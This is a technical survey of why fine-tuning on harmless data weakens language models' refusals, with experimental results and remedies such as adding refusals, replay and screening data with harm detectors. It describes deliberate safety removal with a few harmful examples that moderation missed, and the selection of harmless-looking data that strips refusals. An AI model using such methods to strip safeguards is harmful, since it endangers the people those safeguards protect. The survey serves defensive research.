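# Keeping fine-tuned language models safe with and without safety labels, harm classifiers or new training objectives

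## Why harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals, and what each remedy needs

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job or to give its answers a particular form. Companies that release chat models first train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a model trained this way is called aligned. Customers then fine-tune the aligned model on their own data. The fine-tuned model often refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, even when the data contain nothing harmful.

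Some methods of preserving a model's refusals need written examples of refusals, a detector for harmful text or a different training procedure. Others change only the ordinary training examples, the prompts or the training settings. Which methods should work depends on why refusals weaken, and researchers do not fully agree on the cause.

### Training, refusing and measuring

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes pairs of a prompt and a target answer and adjusts the model's weights so that each target answer becomes more probable. The training objective, or loss, is

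L = −Σ log p(answer | prompt),

with the sum running over the training pairs. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss splits into one term per token: −log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens). A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.01 adds 4.6, and pulls much harder on the weights. No term in the sum concerns harmful requests. If training on recipes happens to wear away refusals, the loss does not register it.

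Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed, trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their scaled product to W, giving the new weights W′ = W + (α/r)BA. The rank r sets how thin the two matrices are, and α scales their effect. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

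Refusal training works in much the same way. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair them with refusals and run SFT on the pairs. Many then add preference training, which raises the probability of answers that human or automated raters rated higher. Both steps rely on safety labels, which are marks made by a person or a model to show which prompts or answers are unsafe.

Researchers test whether refusals hold by sending the model a fixed set of harmful prompts and having a judge, now usually another language model, decide which answers are unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. Papers also call it harmfulness rate or harmful compliance, and their judges and prompts differ enough that figures from two papers are rarely directly comparable. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of 0% but would be useless. Refusing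 harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones, is called over-refusal. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both unsafe answers and over-refusal as drift away from the model's original safety policy.

The last tool is KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another: KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]. Here it compares the next-token predictions of a fine-tuned model with those of the original. It is zero when the predictions match and grows as they differ more.

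### What researchers found in 2023, and since

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca and over Dolly, two widely used sets of everyday instructions with helpful answers. GPT-4 then scored the models' answers to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5, and only answers scoring 5 counted as harmful. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. When the team connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures, the share rose from 0% to 18.8%. Higher learning rates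 and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers. The team suggested two causes, forgetting and a tension between being helpful and being harmless, but did not establish which was responsible.

Both models are long out of date, but the effect has persisted in newer ones and can be far larger. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for five passes over just 100 Alpaca examples, and ASR rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 7.3% to 63.6%. Training the Llama model on 10,000 extra refusal examples first lowered its ASR to 0%, but the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%. This full-weight training was heavy-handed, since it also lowered the Llama model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. LoRA on the same 100 examples left ASR at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for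 Qwen, though with 5,000 examples the Llama figure rose to 44.8%.

The choice of examples affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals, but a dataset can weaken them substantially even without its most damaging examples. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the model's weights least resembled that of harmful data. The attack success rate (ASR) still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

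The kind of task also affects how much harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points, their threshold for weakened refusal, in 84 of the 138. When seven of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, refusal weakened in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly and 15 of 21 on the programming set Code-Alpaca. Maths word problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA) mostly had little effect, though GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Compliance rates also differed by up to 26 points between runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds.

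Narrow tasks may be less safe than the results from Cao and colleagues suggest. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. Cao and colleagues also tested the Llama model, and it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on either narrow task. Differences in the training recipe or the safety test could explain the conflict. Until the cause is known, training a model only on maths is a reason for mild optimism, but the model still needs a safety test.

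### Has the model forgotten what is harmful?

Fine-tuned models apparently still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the two apart in each aligned model, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last token of the user's request, the probe separated them as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

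The change appeared slightly later, at the last token of the prompt template (the fixed text and special tokens that surround a request), where the model computes the first token of its answer. In the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the probe kept a median of 38% of its original separation there, compared with 87% in the rest. The more harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). The contrast between the two positions is less clear on requests from unfamiliar sources, where separation at the request itself dropped to 84% in the weakened models. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

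Recovery experiments support the same conclusion. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 benign examples, then brought its ASR back to 0% with ten safety examples. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Ten examples are unlikely to teach a model what counts as harmful across eleven categories, so the knowledge was probably still there but no longer affected the answer. Researchers disagree about why, and there are three main explanations.

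### The first few words of the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal depends mostly on how an answer opens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of their harmful prompts. The base version of the model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when its answers were forced to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model already tends to continue that opening with a refusal, so refusal training can get nearly all of its effect by making the opening likely. Consistent with this, the per-token KL divergence between the aligned and base models on harmful answers was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model went on to produce harmful content in 42%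 of cases.

Aligned models often open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually go straight to the answer. The model gives that direct opening a low probability, so the loss on the first tokens is large, and so is the resulting weight update. The hypothesis is that these large updates also disrupt refusal openings, which occupy the same position.

The timing of the rise in ASR supports this account. On Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, Llama-2's ASR rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten training steps and ended at 25.5% after more than 600. A lower learning rate over the first ten steps kept the final ASR to 3.8%. But Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's ASR barely rose on the same data, from 1.8% to 2.0%, at a quarter of Llama-2's learning rate. The account may fit Llama-2, or training at a high learning rate, better than it fits aligned models in general.

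### Training answers unlike the model's own

The second possible explanation covers more than refusals. Target answers written by people or another model contain many tokens that the model being trained would not have chosen, and fitting them changes its predictions. Training on text the model itself produces, called on-policy data, changes them less.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and a reward marks the successful ones. At equal performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning lost much less of their earlier ability. The KL divergence between the new and the original model, measured on the new task alone, predicted this loss. A curve fitted to that divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language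 models. In the small experiment, the team could also identify the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which points to the training data rather than SFT itself as the cause.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar view with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training a model on a larger model's answers caused more forgetting than training it on its own. Using the model's own answers generated once, before training, was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new ones at the start of each pass over the data reduced it substantially. This timing is relevant to self-distillation, the remedy in which a model rewrites its training answers.

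It is unclear how far these findings apply to refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting on general benchmarks such as MMLU. Chen and colleagues included two safety sets among their other tasks, but their headline measure averages over all of them. In the grid of Cao and colleagues, training on GSM8K's maths problems mostly did not damage refusals as much as training on Alpaca did. This suggests that distance from the model's own style does not fully explain the damage, because GSM8K's reference solutions are short, written by people, and unlike the way a chat model would usually phrase its answers.

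### A general shift from refusing to complying

Unlike sets of maths problems, Alpaca and Dolly contain many kinds of requests, all of them answered. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that some harmless data can teach an aligned model a general shift from refusing to complying, which carries over to harmful requests. *DataShield* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that benign fine-tuning harms safety mainly by making the model more compliant overall.

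Measurements of the models' internal states fit this explanation. In the fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues probed, the representations of harmful requests just before the answer began had moved toward those of harmless requests, which stayed in place. The representations had moved furthest for the harmful requests that a model went on to comply with. Guo and colleagues measured which words the Llama model favored at each layer. After benign training, the signal for refusing still rose through the layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. They also copied the final layer's state from the aligned model into the damaged one, which recovered 96.9% of its preference for refusing. This recovery is less informative than it seems, because the final layer's state almost entirely determines the next token, whatever caused the damage.

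In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked instead at how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and called the resulting weight change the "danger" direction. They derived a "safety" direction from preference training on safety data. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Some of the movement along the danger direction may come from the method, because SFT produced both that direction and the Dolly model. The timing also conflicts with the first-tokens account. The model's safety score started near 5, fell by about one point during most of the drift, and dropped below 1 only afterward.

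The three explanations can all be true at once. If fine-tuning teaches a model to "just answer", the change would have to appear in the opening tokens, and the model would learn it most easily from answers it would not have given itself. But the first explanation suggests protecting the opening tokens, the second suggests training on answers closer to the model's own, and the third suggests monitoring what the data as a whole teach about when to answer. On present evidence, the compliance shift best explains why instruction data do more damage than exam questions, though it also relies most heavily on correlations.

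### What each remedy needs

Remedies are easiest to compare by what a developer must have in hand before using them.

| Remedy | What it requires | What it can leave as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Add labelled refusals | Harmful prompts with refusals as target answers | Loss, settings, the other examples |
| Screen the data | A harm classifier, or safe and harmful examples from which to build a score | Loss, settings, the examples that pass |
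| Change the objective | Control of the training code; often a running copy of the aligned model | Data |
| Alter the training examples | The aligned model as a rewriter, or ordinary instruction data to mix in | Loss, settings |
| Alter the prompts | Control of the prompt template in training and in use | Answers, loss |
| Alter settings or weights | Control of learning rate and similar choices; for averaging, the original weights | Data, loss |

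These categories are not fully distinct. Constrained SFT changes the loss to keep the first tokens near the aligned model's predictions, but it needs no safety labels. Someone had to define harm to build a detector, even though it may seem label-free to the person who downloads it. The risk score that Wang and colleagues built from their two directions uses 10,000 preference examples and collections of unsafe answers.

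Limited access to the model further narrows the choice of remedy. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the only setting they could change was the number of passes over the data. A customer with that level of access can rewrite training examples, add refusals and choose prompts, but only the provider can change the training objective. Someone who has the model's weights can do all of these, given enough hardware and time.

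Every remedy that works without safety labels still depends on a starting model that somebody aligned using such labels, because the remedy can only preserve safe behaviour that the model already has. Even if one worked perfectly on the base version of Llama-2-7B, whose answers were harmful 68.6% of the time, the model would still answer most harmful requests. Aligned models also vary in how often they refuse. Ministral-8B complied with 24.3% of the harmful requests that Cao and colleagues sent it before they had trained it on anything, so a perfect remedy would leave it at about that level.

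### Three situations

How much a remedy must withstand depends on who chose the data and why.

In *benign fine-tuning*, the data contain no harmful content and nobody is trying to weaken the model's refusals. The developer wants to preserve them and will cooperate with any remedy that helps. Because the weakening is a side effect, a remedy can reduce it without giving up what the data are supposed to teach.

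With *contaminated data*, the developer is just as willing, but some of the examples teach harmful behaviour, either because the data were collected carelessly or because an outsider planted those examples. According to Li and colleagues, researchers who study fine-tuning attacks most often assume planted training data. A remedy that faithfully fits every example will also fit the harmful ones.

In a *deliberate attempt to remove safeguards*, the person who picks the data wants the model to stop refusing. Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8% by fine-tuning it on 100 openly harmful examples. Ten such examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised it to 88.8%, compared with 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. OpenAI's data moderation at the time flagged none of the 100 examples. A provider that runs the training can still impose a remedy on such a customer,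 but someone with a copy of the weights can leave it out.

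## Adding labelled refusals to the training data

The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for harmful requests, so the most direct remedy is to add harmful requests to the training data, with refusals as the target answers.

### How mixing works

The developer collects harmful prompts, often from a public set of requests that people wrote to provoke bad answers. A person or a language model then writes a refusal to each one. The developer decides what share of the training data should be refusals, shuffles them in with the task examples and runs SFT as usual.

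Suppose a developer has 15,000 task examples and wants refusals to make up 3% of the final mixture. They need to add 15,000 × 0.03/0.97 ≈ 464 refusals. Some researchers instead calculate the 3% from the task data alone, which gives 450. Others keep the total at 15,000 by replacing 450 task examples with refusals.

A batch of 32 examples contains about one refusal on average, and 38% of batches contain none. If a refusal is 50 tokens long and a task answer is 200, the 464 refusals make up less than 1% of the target tokens. Their effect on the weights can be proportionally larger, because a refusal adds a lot to the loss once the model starts assigning it a low probability.

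Mixing amounts to a change of objective that needs no new code. If refusals make up a share r of the examples, the average loss over the mixture is (1 − r)L_task + rL_refusal. Dividing by 1 − r gives

L_task + λL_refusal, with λ = r/(1 − r).

A 3% share therefore gives refusals a weight of about 0.03 relative to the task, and a 10% share gives them 0.11.

### How many refusals, and which ones

The usual starting point for this method is *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023). They took 2,000 questions from a public set of provocative prompts, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe responses, and checked the responses by hand. They then trained LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 100 to 2,000 of these safety examples. Without any safety examples, LLaMA-7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness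 began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Scores on three general benchmarks barely changed.

Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. With 2,000 of them, about 9% of the training data, LLaMA-7B gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that this happened because the training data had too few such prompts.

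Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") still complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse instructions. Similarly, training models to refuse plainly worded requests may not teach them to refuse harmful requests written as maths problems.

These were base models with no earlier refusal training, so the experiment shows how many examples it takes to teach refusal. Preserving refusal in an aligned model could take fewer.

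*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) studied which safety examples to add. The team sorted the safety set from Bianchi and colleagues by whether the prompt was harmful and whether the answer refused, since many "safe" examples are helpful answers to innocent questions. Refusals of harmful prompts reduced harm the most. The team then drew such refusals evenly from different categories of harm and compared them with a random draw from the whole safety set. The table gives ASR on disguised harmful prompts after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus the safety examples. Without any safety examples, ASR was about 58%.

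| Safety examples added | Share of mixture | ASR, random draw | ASR, refusals spread over harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection helps most when the developer can add only 100 or 150 examples. At 500, which is enough for most of the benefit, the two methods differ by about one point. Refusals of safe prompts also rose with the number of safety examples, so there is little reason to go far beyond 500 for a dataset of this size.

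### Refusals from the model itself

Developers seldom publish the data with which they aligned a model, and someone else's refusals may not suit it. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, had the aligned model generate a substitute. Their formula for the synthetic data is

Ĉ(x, y) = D̂(x) · P_θ(y | x),

where D̂(x) is the distribution of harmful prompts x that the model generates, and P_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives answer y to prompt x. Training on such data alongside a new task is called generative replay.

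To get the prompts, the team told the model that it had refused a request on a topic such as theft, and asked it to repeat the request. They also wrote the first words of its reply, so it only had to fill in the request. They did this 512 times for each of 38 topics, then removed duplicates, off-topic prompts and text that was unusually predictable or garbled. The model answered the remaining prompts, and WildGuard, a harm classifier, flagged the unsafe answers. The team then instructed the model to refuse, and it wrote a replacement for each flagged answer. If there were enough of these replacements, they made up half of the examples used in training.

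The team justified the substitute by splitting its distance from the original alignment data into two parts:

KL(C_s ‖ Ĉ) = KL(D_s ‖ D̂) + E[KL(μ_s(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x))].

C_s is the original data, D_s its prompts and μ_s its answers, and E averages over the original prompts. The first part is small if the model generates prompts like those in its alignment data, and the second is small if it still answers them as it learned to. That is reasonable to assume for a well-aligned model, but not for one that often complies with harmful requests.

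Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five benign tasks: two sets of maths problems, medical exam questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. Safety examples made up 10% of the data. The table shows the share of harmful answers, averaged over four safety tests. The figures after fine-tuning are also averaged over the five tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are open safety datasets, and the team removed the answers labelled unsafe from both.

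| Model | Before fine-tuning | No safety data | Aegis | BeaverTails | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.7% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 31.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 42.2% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.8% | 43.4% | 13.7% |

Every model was safer after fine-tuning with GR-SAP than before fine-tuning. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models whose developers released their alignment data, and replaying that data gave 0.6%, about the same as GR-SAP. Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, although Mistral's fell from 82% to 73% on the pronoun task, with large differences between runs.

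Much of GR-SAP's improvement comes from its harm classifier, WildGuard. With the Llama model's uncorrected answers in the mixture, harmful answers averaged 5.9%, compared with 6.3% with no safety data. Leaving out the unsafe answers reduced the average to 5.0%, and correcting them reduced it to 0.6%. GR-SAP therefore replaces handwritten labels with labels from a classifier. WildGuard also scored the final tests, which may overstate the method's benefit because the models had already been trained to give answers that WildGuard rates as safe.

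Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, used a similar idea to repair reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They added an instruction before each harmful prompt from an existing dataset, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They discarded any answers that Llama Guard 3, another harm classifier, classified as unsafe. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on the remaining refusals and its own answers to harmless prompts. This is a separate round of safety training, so the results do not show how well the refusals would survive training on a new task.

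Qwen3-4B's attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average score on four reasoning tests rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. It refused 2.8% of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, up from 0.8%. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, refusals from a larger model led to a lower attack success rate on HarmBench (21.3% against 27.1%), but reasoning scores fell by about three points, and the model refused 12% of the safe prompts instead of 1.6%.

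The instruction to refuse was essential. When ThinkSafe left it out and kept a prompt only if five sampled answers were all safe, Qwen3-8B became slightly less safe than it had been at the start. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time passes this filter only 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so the remaining data mostly cover requests the model already refuses. The filter was stricter than ThinkSafe's own, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but this result and GR-SAP's both suggest that replay works best on requests the model currently gets wrong.

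Lee and colleagues also worked out why a model's own refusals should disturb it less. For any collection q of answers that the classifier accepts,

KL(q ‖ p) = −log α + KL(q ‖ p⁺),

where p is the model's own distribution of answers, α is the share of them that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ is the distribution of the accepted ones. The first term is the unavoidable cost of becoming safer. The second is zero only when the training answers are distributed like the model's own accepted answers. The instruction to refuse changes that distribution somewhat, so ThinkSafe's refusals only approximate the ideal.

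### Replay compared with other ways to prevent forgetting

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared six methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. They treated refusal as the earlier task. They aligned Llama-2-7B themselves on 10,000 examples, half of them refusals and half helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it with LoRA on maths problems (GSM8K), film-review sentiment (SST2) or Python code. The methods that store earlier examples could reuse safety examples amounting to 5% of the task data.

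- *Dark Experience Replay* (DER) stores safety prompts with the aligned model's raw output scores and penalises departures from those scores.
- *Refresh Learning* replays refusals and adds a short unlearning step to each update.
- *A-GEM* alters any update that would raise the loss on stored refusals.
- *Learning without Forgetting* (LwF) stores no safety data, and keeps the model's internal states on the task data close to those of the aligned model.
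- *Elastic Weight Consolidation* (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for refusing.
- *MagMax* merges the weight changes from alignment and from the new task after training.

To create contaminated data, the team replaced 10% of the task examples with harmful ones. They then tested the three most balanced methods and the plain mixing of refusals used by Bianchi and colleagues. Each cell gives ASR after training on maths, sentiment and code, in that order.

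| Method | Benign data | 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0 / 6.2 / 46.4% | 76.7 / 78.3 / 86.9% |
| Plain mixing | not tested | 5.8 / 6.4 / 7.2% |
| DER | 0.5 / 0.7 / 0.5% | 2.3 / 5.9 / 1.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 0.2 / 0.0% | not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 1.6 / 0.4% | 16.6 / 15.0 / 6.8% |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3% | 2.7 / 2.1 / 4.3% |
| EWC | 44.8 / 1.6 / 8.7% | not tested |
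| MagMax | 16.0 / 2.2 / 9.3% | not tested |

On benign data, the three methods that kept safety examples did best. On contaminated data, plain mixing, which uses the ordinary loss, removed most of the damage, and DER's extra loss term improved results by a further 0.5 to 5.5 points. A developer who cannot change the objective therefore loses fairly little by using plain mixing.

LwF's figures are identical in the two columns, which suggests a copying error. In a separate test with 20% harmful examples in the maths data, LwF's ASR rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%.

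The starting model may also make replay look unusually effective. Maths training raised ASR to 66% here, but did little harm to most of the commercially aligned models that Cao and colleagues tested. Alignment learned from one modest dataset is probably easier to undo, and replaying examples from that same dataset probably restores it unusually well. Still, DER held ASR to 3.5% on the contaminated maths data with only 50 stored examples.

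### Can one refusal be enough?

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reported that training on a single refusal can restore a model's safety. After fine-tuning the model on the task data, they trained it for ten passes on one example, a brief refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. This extra training took about a minute of computing time for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

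Fine-tuning on dialogue summaries had raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's ASR from 1.5% to 30.9%, and the single refusal brought it down to 0%. The refusal also brought ASR down to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, which had raised it to 95.5%. ASR fell from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, in both cases slightly below its level before fine-tuning. Scores on the fine-tuning tasks hardly changed. GPT-4.1 also recovered fully, but with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's service accepts.

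The effect depended on which refusal example was used. After harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat, three broadly worded refusals each cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 95.2% to 0.3% or less. A refusal to write malware left it at 16.4%, and a refusal to give personal financial advice left it at 15.2%. The main example was selected from 256 candidates by an optimisation procedure that itself needed harmful data, though a developer could reuse that example.

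The main difference from Pham and colleagues, who found that 50 examples barely helped, is timing. Fifty examples in a mixture of 20,000 make up only 0.25% of it, so the task data outweigh them in nearly every update. After fine-tuning, every update comes from the refusal, with no task data to counteract it. Similarly, Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples repaired a model after benign fine-tuning, but thousands of extra refusals beforehand did not protect it. The starting model also matters, because a single example can restore refusals in an aligned model but could hardly teach a base model to refuse.

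Zhang and colleagues explained the result through gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. The gradient from one refusal lay mostly along a few directions, which largely overlapped with those from a batch of refusals. If most refusals push the weights the same way, training on one can have much the same effect as training on many.

The same explanation also raises a concern about over-refusal. A general push toward refusing would lower ASR even if the model could no longer tell harmful requests from innocent ones that sound similar. Zhang and colleagues tested the repaired models on ordinary tasks such as maths and summaries, where this problem would rarely show. Adding too much of the refusal direction directly to the weights did make the model reject harmless requests. The evidence that one refusal can restore refusing is strong, but it is not yet clear whether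 it also restores the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What the refusals cost

Producing refusals now takes little money or time. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 3,000 unsafe answers as refusals, which cost roughly $0.70 and involved a five-hour wait. GR-SAP's pipeline took about 13 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics chip, and its output can be reused for many later tasks. For Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe took 0.45 hours to generate data and 2.6 hours to train, compared with 21.3 hours for a reinforcement-learning alternative. For a careful developer, checking the refusals by hand, as Bianchi and colleagues did, probably costs more than producing them.

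Adding refusals also takes little extra training. In the 15,000-example task, a 3% share of refusals adds 15 steps to the 469 in each pass. Reasoning models need longer refusals, because a bare refusal can teach them to skip their reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from the refusals for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, the model became less safe and did worse on the reasoning tests. The same change made the smallest Qwen3 model slightly safer.

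Over-refusal is a more serious problem. After training on contaminated data, models trained with DER refused between 9% and 16% of safe prompts that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% for ordinary SFT and at most 3% for LwF. DER's memory held refusals from the original alignment data but none of its harmless prompts that sounded harmful. ThinkSafe's training data included harmless prompts too, and its Qwen3 models refused between 1.2% and 6.4% of safe prompts that sounded harmful. Training on fixed refusals with no real reasoning raised the refusal rate to between 32% and 84%. Adding helpful answers to harmless requests is therefore a sensible precaution, though no experiment here isolates its effect. A larger share of safety data can also make a model less safe. When Fang and colleagues raised the share of GR-SAP data from 10% to 30%, the Llama model's rate of harmful answers on one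 test after maths training rose from 0.9% to 8.1%.

Borrowed safety data can also make a model less safe. In tests by Fang and colleagues, Aegis made three of four models safer but more than doubled OLMo 2's rate of harmful answers, and BeaverTails made three of the four much less safe. They blamed noisy data and poor coverage. The work of Pham and colleagues suggests a simpler reason for the BeaverTails result. Many of the dataset's "safe" answers are not refusals, and training on rewritten refusals to its harmful prompts gave a lower ASR than training on its own safe answers. A developer who borrows a safety dataset should therefore read some of the answers before training on them.

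Even genuine refusals can harm a model's reasoning if they come from a very different model. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on the reasoning tests after training on safety data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of about the same size. This is a strong reason to have a model write its own refusals, provided there is a reliable way to check them.

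## Screening the training data with harm detectors

Screening removes damaging examples from the training data, whereas adding refusals only counteracts their effect. The developer scores each example by how much it is likely to weaken safety, removes those that score above a chosen threshold, and runs SFT as usual on the rest. Gentler versions give risky examples less weight in the loss, or exclude only their riskiest passages from it. Since nobody knows in advance which scores are dangerous, researchers often remove a fixed share of the data, usually the highest-scoring 20%.

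### Setting a threshold

The most familiar detectors are content moderation models such as OpenAI's Moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard, which a developer can run over a dataset with no preparation. Other detectors score the data using a language model's internals.

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, used a score simple enough to work out by hand. The model reads each training example and produces an internal representation z, a long list of numbers. The developer subtracts the average representation μ and finds the direction v, of length 1, along which the examples vary most. An example's score is

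s = [(z − μ) · v]²,

and the developer removes every example with a score above the threshold τ. The method assumes that harmful examples are a minority lying far from the rest, so that the direction of greatest variation points towards them.

Suppose each representation had only two numbers, with v = (0.8, 0.6) and τ = 4. A harmful example at (2, 1) relative to the average scores (0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1)² = 2.2² = 4.84, which is above τ, so the developer removes it. Another harmful example, at (1, 1.5), scores 1.7² = 2.89 and stays in the data. A harmless but unusual example at (−1.5, −1.5) scores (−2.1)² = 4.41 because squaring discards the sign, so the developer wrongly removes it as a false positive.

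Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. Here is how it might go for 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful:

| Threshold τ | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Examples left | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 27 | 913 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 830 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 95 | 270 | 635 | 0.8% |

At τ = 4 the detector wrongly flags only 10% of the harmless examples. These still make up more than half of what the developer throws away, because harmless examples are so much more common than harmful ones.

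Choi and colleagues chose their threshold using 100 labelled examples. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, a quarter of them harmful. Without filtering, 39.9% of the model's answers were harmful. Their filter reduced this to 28.8%, while removing the same number of examples at random gave 37.9%. Asking a language model whether each example was harmful did not help (40.6%).

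They also tried perfect moderation, removing exactly the examples that BeaverTails labels as harmful. When 30% of the data was harmful, 32.0% of the model's answers were still harmful after this filtering, slightly more than the 29.6% with their own imperfect filter. Accurate labels for harmful text were evidently not enough to keep the model safe.

### Why moderation misses harmless-looking examples

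A moderation model classifies a text by its content, but the damage depends on how training on the text changes the weights, so examples with harmless content can still make a model less safe. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) used keywords to remove harmful content and refusals from Alpaca, then picked the 100 remaining examples whose representations in Llama-2-7B-Chat were most similar to those of known harmful examples. Training on these 100 raised the model's attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 71.0%, compared with 13.0% for 100 random examples and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful ones.

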